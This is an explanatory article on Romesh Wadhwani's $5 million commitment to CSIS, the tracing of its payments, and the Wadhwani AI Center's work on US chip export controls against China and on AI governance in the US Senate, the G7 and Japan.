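# The Wadhwani gift to CSIS and the AI policy center it paid for

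## The donor, the think tank and the $5 million commitment, 2011 to 2023

On April 3, 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, announced that Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur on its board, had committed $5 million to found a research center on artificial intelligence. CSIS named it the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies (now the Wadhwani AI Center) and made Gregory C. Allen, a former Defense Department official, its first director. In the announcement, CSIS said the center would help policymakers and government officials understand fast-changing technologies and what they mean for US national security.

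A think tank is an organization that researches public policy and tries to inform the people who make it. CSIS, a bipartisan nonprofit, has worked on foreign policy and national security since 1962. According to its *Financial Information* page, CSIS gets its money from individuals, private foundations, corporations and government agencies. It can spend general support as it chooses, but restricted funding only on the project or program the donor named. It invests the principal of an endowment gift and spends about 4% of the fund's average value each year.

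A donor may also make a commitment, which is a promise of money that can be paid over several years. According to CSIS's *Financial Report* for fiscal 2023, which ended that September, its accountants record a commitment with no conditions as revenue in the year the donor makes it, with a discount for sums due later. CSIS can therefore report a gift as revenue long before it receives most of the cash.

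A multi-year pledge from a trustee, a member of the board that oversees CSIS, was an ordinary way for the think tank to raise money. At the end of fiscal 2023, trustees owed $41.2 million of the $51.7 million that donors had promised but not yet paid.

### The India chair

Wadhwani studied at the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. He founded Aspect Development, a supply chain software company that merged with i2 Technologies in 2000, and later ran Symphony Technology Group, a group of software and service companies in Palo Alto. He was already a CSIS trustee in January 2011, when he gave the think tank its first program named after him.

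The Wadhwani Chair in US-India Policy Studies was a named senior post with a research program around it. Rediff reported in *US millionaire Wadhwani sets up India chair at CSIS* (2011) that the Wadhwani Foundation, which Romesh Wadhwani had set up with his wife Kathleen, would pay for the chair, but did not give a sum. The chair replaced the South Asia Program that the retired diplomat Teresita Schaffer had led since 1998. Its first holder was Karl Inderfurth, an assistant secretary of state for South Asian affairs in the Clinton administration. The chair's agenda included energy, climate change and regional security, but CSIS put special emphasis on policies to speed up India's economic development, which was also the foundation's cause.

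Twelve years later, CSIS set up the AI center in a similar way. A trustee funded it, CSIS named it after him, and a former government official ran it.

The India program still exists, but its title no longer includes the Wadhwani name. In 2022 the MacArthur Foundation still called it the "CSIS-Wadhwani Chair" on its *Center for Strategic & International Studies* grant page, which described a two-year, $300,000 grant for work on electricity distribution in India. Wadhwani was therefore not the only donor to the India work. By December 2025 the program was called the CSIS *Chair on India and Emerging Asia Economics*. Richard Rossow held the chair, and its remit also covered other emerging economies in Asia.

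### Allen and the AI Council

A year before the gift, CSIS had begun work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. In April 2022 it hired Allen to direct a new AI Governance Project and to be a senior fellow in its Strategic Technologies Program.

Allen had been director of strategy and policy at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. According to CSIS's 2022 notice of his appointment, he oversaw the department's AI strategy there, pushed for policy and staffing changes to speed up its adoption of AI, and developed mechanisms for AI governance and ethics. He also led talks with foreign governments and militaries, including China's. Earlier, he headed market analysis and competitive strategy at the rocket company Blue Origin. He holds a joint degree in public policy and business from Harvard. His 2022 paper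 on export controls, the government rules that ban or require a license for the sale of certain technology abroad, also came before the Wadhwani commitment.

In October 2022 CSIS added an AI Council, with Allen as executive director. Its purpose was to help the leading democracies agree on a common approach to regulating AI before their rules drifted apart. The council was to advise governments and bodies such as the Group of Seven, and to publish three white papers. CSIS's 2022 announcement of the council listed 17 members, and nearly half of them ran large companies or divisions of them:

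- **Company executives:** Julie Sweet of Accenture and Brad Smith of Microsoft (the co-chairs), Albert Bourla of Pfizer, Alfred Kelly of Visa, Cedrik Neike of Siemens Digital Industries, Jun Sawada of NTT, Emma Walmsley of GSK and Kenichiro Yoshida of Sony.
- **Universities and research institutes:** Genevieve Bell of the Australian National University, Antonio Krüger of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Rafael Reif of MIT and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute.
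- **Former officials and heads of associations:** France Cordova, once director of the US National Science Foundation; Yuko Harayama, formerly of Japan's Cabinet Office; Roger Taylor, former chair of Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation; and Frank Heemskerk of the European Round Table for Industry.

Wadhwani was not on the council. By the time he made his commitment, Allen already had a program at CSIS and access to some very senior people in business, but little restricted money. CSIS recorded $90,000 in restricted gifts for AI governance in the fiscal year that ended in September 2022, though it could also have spent general support on the project.

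### The announcement of April 2023

CSIS promised that Allen would recruit and lead a staff of technology experts and practitioners to produce research and policy recommendations. It also promised to appoint a "distinguished Board of Advisors" and to work with officials and with experts in universities and business. The announced field extended beyond AI to biotechnology, advanced computing and semiconductors. Wadhwani spoke of technologies that could make the world safer and healthier but also posed "considerable national security challenges".

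CSIS did not state over how many years Wadhwani would pay, whether he had attached conditions, or what part, if any, he would have in choosing subjects or people. It also named no advisors and gave no budget or number of staff. The Wadhwani Foundation's *CSIS Launches Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies* (2023) is a copy of the CSIS text and adds none of these details.

It is a little unclear who gave the money. In the announcement, CSIS credited the $5 million to Wadhwani personally, as a trustee. On the page for its *Launch Event* (2023), where Allen and Wadhwani spoke that same afternoon, it credited "a generous donation from the Wadhwani Foundation" and thanked the Wadhwani Charitable Foundation for supporting the event. The two foundations are probably the same body, since Cause IQ's *Wadhwani Charitable Foundation* profile lists "Wadhwani Foundation" as another name for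 the charitable foundation, a private foundation in Los Altos, California, whose trustees are Romesh and Kathleen Wadhwani.

A private foundation must list its grants on a public annual tax return, Form 990-PF. Individual donors file no such return, so any part of the $5 million that Wadhwani paid himself, rather than through the foundation, would not appear there.

### The payments

Databases that copy figures from tax returns list two grants from the foundation to CSIS. Grantable's *Wadhwani Charitable Foundation* profile lists a grant of $1,000,000 on the return for 2024, the second largest of the foundation's 13 grants that year. Cause IQ's *Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS)* profile lists a grant of $1,379,167 without a year.

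Because the larger grant's year is missing, it could be the first installment for the center or could be older than the center. Intellispect's *Wadhwani Charitable Foundation* page rules out 2022, listing six grants from the foundation that year, none of them to CSIS. GrantExec's *Wadhwani Charitable Foundation* page labels its figures a year late. It lists the same six grants under 2023, and the assets it gives for that year, $137.4 million, are the 2022 figure in Siviq's *Wadhwani Charitable Foundation* record. The GrantExec page is therefore not evidence that CSIS got nothing from the foundation in 2023, the year of the launch. With the labels corrected, its figures also rule out 2017 to 2020, when the foundation made no grant above $1.3 million.

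That leaves 2021 and 2023 as the possible years. Cause IQ added a batch of grants to its CSIS profile in December 2024, about when tax returns for 2023 would have been new, so 2023 is the better guess. If that guess is right and both grants were for the center, the foundation had paid $2.4 million by the end of 2024, a little under half of the commitment.

The tax return doesn't establish that either grant was for the AI center. The stated purpose of both is "general public support", which, read literally, means CSIS could spend the money on anything, and the same foundation had also paid for the India chair. But the phrase is also weak evidence that the grants were not for the center. The foundation used it for all six of its grants in 2022 and for gifts to Indian universities in 2024, so it looks like a stock entry and may reveal very little about what Wadhwani and CSIS had agreed.

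CSIS's audited accounts are better evidence. They list each program with restricted money separately, and a "Wadhwani Center" line first appears in fiscal 2023. This is very likely the AI center, because the India chair already existed the year before, when there was no Wadhwani line. The figures for fiscal 2024 come from the accounts published with CSIS's *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report* (2025). "Released" means CSIS used the money for its stated purpose.

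| Restricted line | Fiscal year | Added | Released | Left at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance | 2022 | $90,000 | $2,875 | $87,125 |
| AI Governance | 2023 | $0 | $87,125 | $0 |
| Wadhwani Center | 2023 | $5,885,000 | $649,879 | $5,235,121 |
| Wadhwani Center | 2024 | $500,000 | $1,385,337 | $4,349,784 |

So CSIS treated the money as restricted to the center, regardless of what the foundation wrote on its return. The $5 million must make up most of the $5,885,000 added in the first year. CSIS does not break the line down by donor, so the remaining $885,000 or so and the $500,000 added in fiscal 2024 could have come from Wadhwani or from other donors. The balances can also include pledges that donors had not yet paid.

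### How large the gift was

The $5 million commitment equals about 5% of CSIS's revenue in fiscal 2023. That revenue was $98.8 million on the think tank's tax return, as reported in Impala's *Center for Strategic and International Studies* profile, and $101.7 million in its audited accounts. The audited figure is higher mostly because it includes investment gains that the return leaves out. Revenue was unusually high that year because CSIS booked several large gifts and pledges, including a $9.7 million endowment for another named center, the Hess Center. Revenue had been $59.8 million the year before and fell to $63.5 million the year after.

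Spending is a steadier measure. CSIS's expenses in fiscal 2024 were $65.0 million in its audited accounts and $65.1 million on its tax return. The foundation's $1 million grant of 2024 equals about 1.5% of a year's expenses, and the $1.39 million that CSIS released for the center that year equals about 2%, shares too small for CSIS to depend on the foundation.

The commitment was more than 55 times the restricted money that CSIS had recorded for AI governance in fiscal 2022. At the end of fiscal 2023, the center held over a quarter of all restricted project money at CSIS, more than any other program, and it still held the most a year later. Allen's program, previously one of the smallest restricted lines in the accounts, now had several years of funding.

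CSIS holds the money as project funding, not as an endowment, so it will eventually run out. An endowment of $5 million would have yielded roughly $200,000 a year indefinitely. The center spent almost seven times that much in fiscal 2024. At that rate, and with no new funding, the $4.35 million left in September 2024 would last until about the end of 2027.

The latest sign of Wadhwani money at CSIS is in the think tank's *Foundation and Nonprofit* donor list, which its *Our Donors* page dates to fiscal 2025, the year ending in September 2025. The Wadhwani Foundation is one of 18 donors in the top band, $250,000 and up. The list doesn't give the exact amount, which could be another installment on the 2023 commitment or a new gift. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether Wadhwani has renewed the commitment.

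## Export controls and competition with China, 2022 to 2026

Allen is best known in Washington for his work on export controls for AI chips. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the technology for making them. Allen explained the new rules that month in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, paid for the paper. Wadhwani's commitment came six months after the paper was published.

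### The four targets

A month before the rules came out, the department had told Nvidia and AMD, the leading US designers of AI chips, to stop selling their best products to China. Critics said that Chinese designers would gain the customers these companies lost and use the revenue to catch up. Allen thought this reasoning was sound but that the critics had missed that the October rules also restricted the tools Chinese companies would need to make substitutes.

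The controls on AI chips applied to every buyer in China, including US companies with data centers there. Sellers needed a license for any chip above a set performance level, and officials told them to expect refusals. In 2015 the government had tried a narrower ban, barring Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to a Chinese military university. The university bought them through shell companies and kept building supercomputers. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* says US companies obeyed the older military-only rules, but resellers in China got the chips to the military anyway.

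The department next targeted chip design software, which engineers use to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip. The three leading suppliers are all headquartered in the United States. Because Chinese designers could pirate the software, the department relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with US technology. Any factory in the world that made a high-end AI chip for a Chinese designer would risk losing access to US machines.

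The department also restricted chipmaking equipment, to stop China from making the chips at home. The limits covered factories making logic chips at 16 nanometers or below (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes), with similar limits for memory chips. The US had previously tried to keep China about two generations behind. Allen saw the new rules as an attempt to push Chinese factories below the level they had already reached, partly by cutting off spare parts and visits from US engineers.

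Finally, the department restricted the components that Chinese companies would need to build such equipment themselves. Allen considered this the most durable US advantage, because China would have to reproduce seven decades of industrial work.

Allen called the policy "astutely targeted" but listed several gaps, though not the one that Nvidia soon used. Chinese companies could still buy chips for data centers outside China and smuggle them home. The United States had acted without firm commitments from its allies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, had too little money and staff.

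### How the A800 escaped the first rule

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it met thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The rule measured processing power by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and the threshold was 4,800. For 16-bit operations, that is 300 trillion per second, the figure Allen gave in his paper. The interconnect speed had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second. The government added this condition to cover chips that companies link together by the thousand to train AI models, but not those in game consoles.

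Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a 400-gigabyte-per-second interconnect, so it needed no license.

In a 2025 CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Allen described how Nvidia did this so fast. US officials had assumed a new chip for China would take years to develop. But Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacturing. According to Allen's industry sources, it blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their interconnect. The H800, a slowed version of the newer H100, required minor redesign.

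CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* quotes the Commerce Department's judgment that chips with the slower link still gave Chinese customers "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 the department dropped the interconnect condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a license. This change covered the A800. The department also added a test of processing power relative to chip area, to cover smaller chips that buyers could combine.

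Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, ten months before it acted. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year after October 2022, although that figure includes chips with little use in AI.

### The allies and Huawei's phone

The controls on equipment depended on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies dominate lithography, which uses light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. Both countries agreed in January 2023 to join the US controls but kept the terms secret. In March, a month before announcing the Wadhwani commitment, CSIS published *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, in which Allen and the CSIS trade specialist Emily Benson tried to work out those terms.

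Allen and Benson started from Dutch law. The Netherlands already controlled the lithography machines listed under the international Wassenaar Arrangement, but the list covered only those using light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometers. In practice this meant extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the Dutch had stopped licensing for China in 2019. A new deal therefore had to cover more machines, most likely immersion machines, which use light of exactly 193 nanometers and can also make advanced chips. European law lets a member state require export licenses for unlisted goods that might contribute to nuclear weapons or missiles. Allen and Benson thought this helped explain why the United States had talked so much about Chinese nuclear weapons research to justify its own rules.

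The Dutch rules that took effect in September 2023 confirmed the main inference, covering both EUV and the most advanced of these older-generation machines. Japan had issued its own equipment rules in May, which CSIS translated in *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Allen and Benson wanted Germany and South Korea to join next, since both make parts or machines that China could buy instead.

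By then Allen was running the Wadhwani center. One of its first publications, listed on CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page, was a brief on the Indo-Pacific's role in the chip supply chain. The first big test of the controls came in August 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. US policy since 2020 had aimed to keep SMIC from making chips below 10 nanometers.

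In CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023), Allen attributed part of the failure to the wording of the 2020 rule. It told officials to refuse licenses for equipment "uniquely required" for advanced chips, but almost all the equipment used to make advanced chips can also make older ones. Companies pointed this out in their applications, and the department often approved them. Allen cited a Reuters count that suppliers to SMIC received 188 licenses worth nearly $42 billion between November 2020 and April 2021.

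The allies' late start gave SMIC more time. China's imports of chipmaking equipment, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data. Allen concluded that the United States was bearing nearly all the downsides of an aggressive policy without getting all its benefits. He recommended extending the controls to South Korea, Germany and ideally the whole European Union, and giving allied governments legal power over foreign subsidiaries and the transfer of know-how. He also wanted better intelligence and more money for enforcement.

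The customs figures are public, but much of the paper relies on unnamed industry sources, who did not always agree. One called illegal diversion of US parts and materials "rampant". Others said that rumors of complete machines being diverted were false. Allen reported both accounts and asked the government to investigate.

### What the controls did to equipment makers

The center's most systematic study of the controls is *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), which Allen wrote with funding from the research organization RAND. He used company accounts, market data, trade statistics and Chinese policy documents to check critics' claims that the controls were reducing US toolmakers' sales and strengthening their Chinese rivals.

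In 2023, Chinese toolmakers still supplied only 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6% of what factories in China bought, though the research firm Bernstein put the second figure nearer 15%. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015, before the main controls, and somewhat more slowly after 2021.

Foreign suppliers' sales of chipmaking equipment in China kept rising. Revenue at the three largest US suppliers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. Allen thought the most likely explanation was that Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before new rules could stop them. In 2024 the chief executive of ASML, the Dutch lithography company, expected Chinese purchases to fall because customers were struggling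 to absorb the machines they had already bought.

Allen also found that the three companies increasingly supplied China from outside the United States. He took their revenue from China, subtracted services and unrelated products, and compared the result with US government figures for equipment exported to China from the United States. If all the machines had shipped from US factories, the two numbers would have been about equal. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024, so by 2024 roughly two-thirds of the machines were coming from other countries. Industry sources told Allen that companies had initially done this to legally avoid rules that covered only goods shipped from the United States. He proposed applying the rules to US technology wherever a company makes it.

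Allen acknowledges a large gap in the study, which leaves out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries because they publish no figures. Huawei leads China's effort to replace foreign tools, so if its spending jumped after 2022, the apparent slowdown in Chinese research spending could be misleading. Allen also says the data fit more than one explanation: the controls may have cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign help, or the rush to buy foreign machines may have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones.

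### DeepSeek, Huawei and smuggling

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model close in performance to the best American models of mid-2024. DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model, released a month earlier, cost under $6 million. Many commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed. Allen responded in the DeepSeek report, published that March.

DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s, which were legal until October 2023, so Allen treated its success largely as a delayed result of the flawed first rule. He also argued that the controls were hurting the company. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money was no obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also estimated that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same result.

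Allen was more worried about Huawei, which had used shell companies to order AI chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Government officials told Allen that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies (individual pieces of silicon) and that Huawei now had all of them. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips needs two dies, and about three-quarters of the chips survive final assembly, so the dies would be enough for roughly 750,000 working chips. DeepSeek had reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance at running AI models, but was unattractive for training them.

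SMIC was also expanding. According to Allen's sources, it had acquired idle US machines from other Chinese factories and aimed to process 50,000 silicon wafers a month at 7 nanometers by the end of 2025. A wafer holds about 80 of Huawei's dies, so a factory making only those dies would produce 4 million a month. But only about 20% were fully functional, which would leave 800,000, enough for 400,000 Ascend 910Cs before assembly losses.

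Fortune (2025) contrasted the 20% figure with the 40% reported by the Financial Times. The higher figure would double the output and, according to the Financial Times, make the chips profitable. Allen's sources stood by 20%, and Allen thought the 40% figure might include chips with degraded performance. Both figures come from unnamed sources.

Smuggling became a problem after the United States banned the A800 and H800. Allen cited reporting by The Information on eight networks that each claimed deals worth more than $100 million. BIS, with fewer than 600 employees and a budget just under $200 million, had to police these networks along with every other controlled export. Allen wanted Congress to give it more money and specialists, and the intelligence agencies to give it more help. He thought that even with this support, controls could only slow China down, and the United States could not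 expect a lead of more than a year or two.

CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page lists a September 2025 podcast episode by Allen and the program manager Sadie McCullough on whether China was done with Nvidia's chips. In late 2025 Allen, by then a senior adviser to the center, told a Senate subcommittee that denying China advanced chips and the means to make them was the most important US move in the AI race so far, and that the equipment controls were the most important of all. His testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, reused whole passages from the 2024 study.

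### The case against the controls

Some of the sharpest criticism came from elsewhere in CSIS. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says that the controls "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to replace US equipment, because customers no longer trusted American suppliers. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* likewise concludes that the controls sped up Beijing's push for self-reliance while making limited progress toward their main goals.

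Allen replies that China would have tried to replace US tools anyway. Its 2015 industrial plan already set targets for domestic equipment, and China came to dominate solar cells without any US controls on the machines that make them. He concedes that the controls made Chinese companies more eager to replace US tools, but argues that this didn't make them able to, and that the rules after 2022 also took away foreign parts and advice.

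One of Allen's examples seems to help the critics more than he allows. He cites the Chinese memory maker YMTC to show that substitution came before the controls. YMTC put more than 800 people to work on removing American technology in 2019, when no significant controls applied to it. But it did so because it feared future controls, a year after Washington had cut off the telecom company ZTE, so US policy was still a cause.

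Critics also say that the controls cost US companies revenue they would have spent on research. *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this argument and also cites the risk of Chinese retaliation. ITIF (2025) modeled the damage if the controls led to a complete break with the Chinese market. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites a New York Fed study that found that affected US companies also lost business with Chinese firms that the controls did not cover, and did not make up for it with new partners in allied countries.

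Allen answers that world demand for chips determines demand for equipment, so a machine that China cannot buy will go to a factory in Taiwan or Arizona instead. He argues similarly that Nvidia could not make enough AI chips for all its customers, so every chip kept out of China went to someone else. The Nvidia argument holds only while chips are scarce. The strong equipment sales in his 2024 study are also weaker evidence than they seem because, by his own account, stockpiling had brought future sales forward.

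ITIF and Allen are closer on equipment controls than they seem. ITIF's 2023 complaint was mainly about controls on chips, not on what it called truly "choke-point" manufacturing equipment. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, also supports Allen on this point. Its *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* finds that equipment controls significantly set back China's production of AI chips.

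Nvidia has opposed the chip controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure at a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, saying they had spurred Chinese competitors. According to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, Huang and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, campaigned for permission to sell China the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful chip.

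### The H200 and the rules of 2026

On January 13, 2026, the Trump administration published a policy for licensing exports of the H200 and similar chips to China. According to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, exporters must certify that they have sold China less than half as many chips of a given model as they have sold in the United States. They must also have the chips tested in the United States and keep them from certain users. The US government takes 25% of the revenue.

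The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, called the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. CNAS (2026) calculated that China could acquire nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent under the cap, more than twice what its own factories were likely to make that year. Some members of Congress wanted tighter controls instead, and IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes growing congressional interest in limiting China's use of advanced chips through cloud services abroad.

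In February a Commerce Department official told a House committee that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had sold no H200s in China, as reported in The Sun Daily's *No Nvidia H200 AI chips sold in China despite eased US rules* (2026). By mid-May the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but according to Brookings there were still no sales because the Chinese government objected. It is unclear whether that has changed since.

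Beijing's refusal fits Allen's claim that no change in US policy would make China stop trying to replace American technology. It also fits the critics' claim that China learned from years of controls not to depend on that technology.

### Did the center change policy?

Officials have listened to Allen. Ten days after the center's launch, he testified to a commission that advises Congress on China (Allen 2023, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*). He testified to a House committee in 2025 (CSIS, *DeepSeek*), drawing many of his remarks from that year's report, and then to the Senate. The Wire China called him one of the most influential analysts in Washington on chip controls. The center says it frequently advises officials of both parties, but private briefings leave little public record.

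It is much harder to find a decision that the center changed. The best candidate is the government's later decision to close a gap Allen pointed out in October 2022, which let Chinese companies buy restricted chips for their operations abroad. By 2025 their foreign subsidiaries could not legally buy an H100. But anyone who read the rule could see the gap, and officials may well have found it themselves. They noticed the A800 problem within two months, long before Allen published his account of it.

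The government did not adopt other recommendations. Allen had been asking for a much larger enforcement budget since 2022, and in March 2025 he still called BIS's resources grossly inadequate. In February 2025, the Justice Department had disbanded a unit that prosecuted companies for evading export controls. The H200 decision went against the center's best-known argument soon after Allen had presented that argument to the Senate.

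## AI governance, defense and a new director, 2023 to 2026

While Allen wrote about chips, the center also advised governments on how to regulate AI and advised the US military on how to use it. In early June 2023, CSIS hired John Costello, the first chief of staff of the Office of the National Cyber Director, as the center's deputy director (CSIS, 2023). Two weeks later, Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, came to CSIS to announce a plan for regulating AI.

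### The SAFE framework

Schumer called the plan SAFE Innovation. In the transcript from CSIS (2023), Schumer says innovation must be the "North Star" of AI policy but that the public will turn against AI without guardrails. The letters stand for four goals:

- **Security:** keeping foreign adversaries and criminals from exploiting American AI, and protecting workers whose jobs it threatens.
- **Accountability:** rules on how companies develop, audit and deploy AI, including credit for artists and writers whose work they use.
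- **Foundations:** protecting democracy, especially elections. Schumer warned that campaigns could be using convincing fake footage of candidates within a year.
- **Explainability:** requiring companies to tell users in simple terms why a system gave a particular answer, without making them reveal their algorithms. Schumer thought this might be the hardest goal, since even experts often don't know the reason.

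The speech left difficult choices open, such as how much the government should intervene and how to balance open and private AI systems. Ordinary committee hearings were too slow, so Schumer planned to work through these choices in a series of "AI Insight Forums", where developers, critics, workers and security experts would debate in front of senators. When Allen asked how long legislation would take, Schumer said months, not years.

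The center's part in this was small. Allen asked the questions after the speech and thanked Schumer on the center's behalf, but the contact on the event notice worked in CSIS's congressional affairs office. Schumer said Senate staff had developed the framework after talking to more than 100 groups. The event shows that the center had access to Schumer two months after its launch, but not that it influenced the plan.

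The Senate held nine forums that fall. On May 15, 2024, almost 11 months after the speech, Schumer and three other senators released a 31-page roadmap (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). According to IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, the senators asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation but called for few explicit guardrails. They mostly told committees to look at how existing laws could apply. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) noted criticism of the roadmap's focus on innovation and lack of detail. Congress did not pass the comprehensive law Schumer had wanted, and in January 2025 President Trump repealed the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

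### Allen's advice on military AI

Allen spoke at the ninth forum, on national security, on December 6, 2023. In *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*, he told the senators that the Defense Department's own policies and processes were holding back its use of AI more than the state of the technology was. He asked Congress to work on four problems.

The first was computing. Each weapons program bought and maintained its own computers, so command centers filled with one-of-a-kind systems that could not easily share data, and every new program started almost from scratch. Allen wanted the department to pay for shared infrastructure modeled on Platform One, an Air Force system for developing and running software.

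He also wanted the department to pick a few important uses of AI and make them programs of record, which have their own funding and a military service responsible for them. AI projects outside such programs often stalled after the development stage because no organization could sustain them. He cited the cheap, expendable autonomous systems in the department's new Replicator initiative as a good candidate.

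The third problem was that developers heard too little from the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The commands can supply the real-world data and testing that AI systems need, but rules on staff positions and on what each category of money could buy made it hard for them to spend time helping developers. Finally, Allen said the military rarely promoted people for their skills in AI, data or software, and that the few civilian experts in government wasted much of their time fighting bureaucracy.

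Allen's three-page statement draws mainly on his time at the department. He didn't give costs or say how much delay each barrier caused, and he cited Platform One as a success without figures. The statement is useful as an insider's diagnosis, but it doesn't establish which of the four problems matters most.

### A code of conduct for the G7

Much of the center's governance work aimed to get democracies to adopt compatible rules. Before the Group of Seven (G7) summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the AI Council that Allen ran at CSIS urged the leaders to agree on common terms, joint technical standards and mutually recognized principles, according to CSIS. At the summit, the leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, and that October the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI.

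Allen and his research assistant Georgia Adamson thought the code's 11 principles were too vague for companies to implement. In CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024), they proposed making the code specific enough for the European Union to use. The EU's AI Act called for codes of practice for developers of the most powerful models, and a draft was due by February 2025. If the G7 finished a detailed version of its code by then, the EU could presume that companies following it also complied with the European code. Companies would then have one set of requirements to meet instead of two, and the other G7 countries would get some influence over European rules.

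Allen and Adamson recommended a second meeting of G7 ministers in late 2024 and formal consultation with AI companies. Because the G7 has no permanent staff, they wanted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to monitor compliance. They reported that members of the European Parliament who had helped draft the AI Act supported the idea. Their support was encouraging but not decisive, since the European Commission would implement the act. The Japanese government, which had started the Hiroshima process, paid for the paper.

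Hiroki Habuka, a law professor at Kyoto University and a nonresident associate of the center, took up the same problem in CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2024), written with David Socol de la Osa and funded by Microsoft. They wanted the G7 to add a list of typical risks to the code, along with a way to sort AI systems by how much harm they could do. Companies would publish transparency reports in one standard format and share information about incidents in another. They also suggested that the G7 consider certification for high-risk systems and compensation for people whom AI harms. They argued that even a voluntary code could matter, because courts might refer to it in liability cases and governments could write it into their laws.

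The G7 made some progress on monitoring. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) notes that leading AI companies agreed to report on how they follow the code. But the G7 leaders largely ignored AI governance at their June 2025 summit in Canada. Work has continued at a lower level among a wider group of countries that support the process. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* page says this group adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026.

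### Japan's lighter rules

Japan had led the G7 effort, and in early 2024 it seemed about to regulate AI at home. Its governing party and a Cabinet Office team both recommended new rules for large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. In February 2025 a government study group dropped that idea, preferring to rely on existing laws for each industry and voluntary measures by companies.

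Habuka explained the reversal in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025). The risks were complex, and nobody could yet assess the safety of advanced models well. Trump's repeal of the Biden order had also set a precedent, and the governing party had lost its majority in October 2024, which made ambitious laws harder to pass. Habuka thought the new approach was reasonable, arguing that AI mostly amplifies existing risks and creates few new ones.

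Habuka worried that small companies would lack the resources to manage risks on their own. He wanted a new government body to keep publishing guidance on how existing laws apply, how to test AI systems and how to write contracts for them. He also wanted it to work in the open, unlike the study group, and not to criticize companies over information they volunteered. Otherwise companies that cooperated would be worse off than those that refused.

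Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law took full effect on September 1. In CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (2025), Habuka describes a law meant to encourage AI. The law created a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy, and it lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies. It asks companies to cooperate but doesn't penalize those that refuse, although they can still face penalties under other laws, such as privacy and copyright laws.

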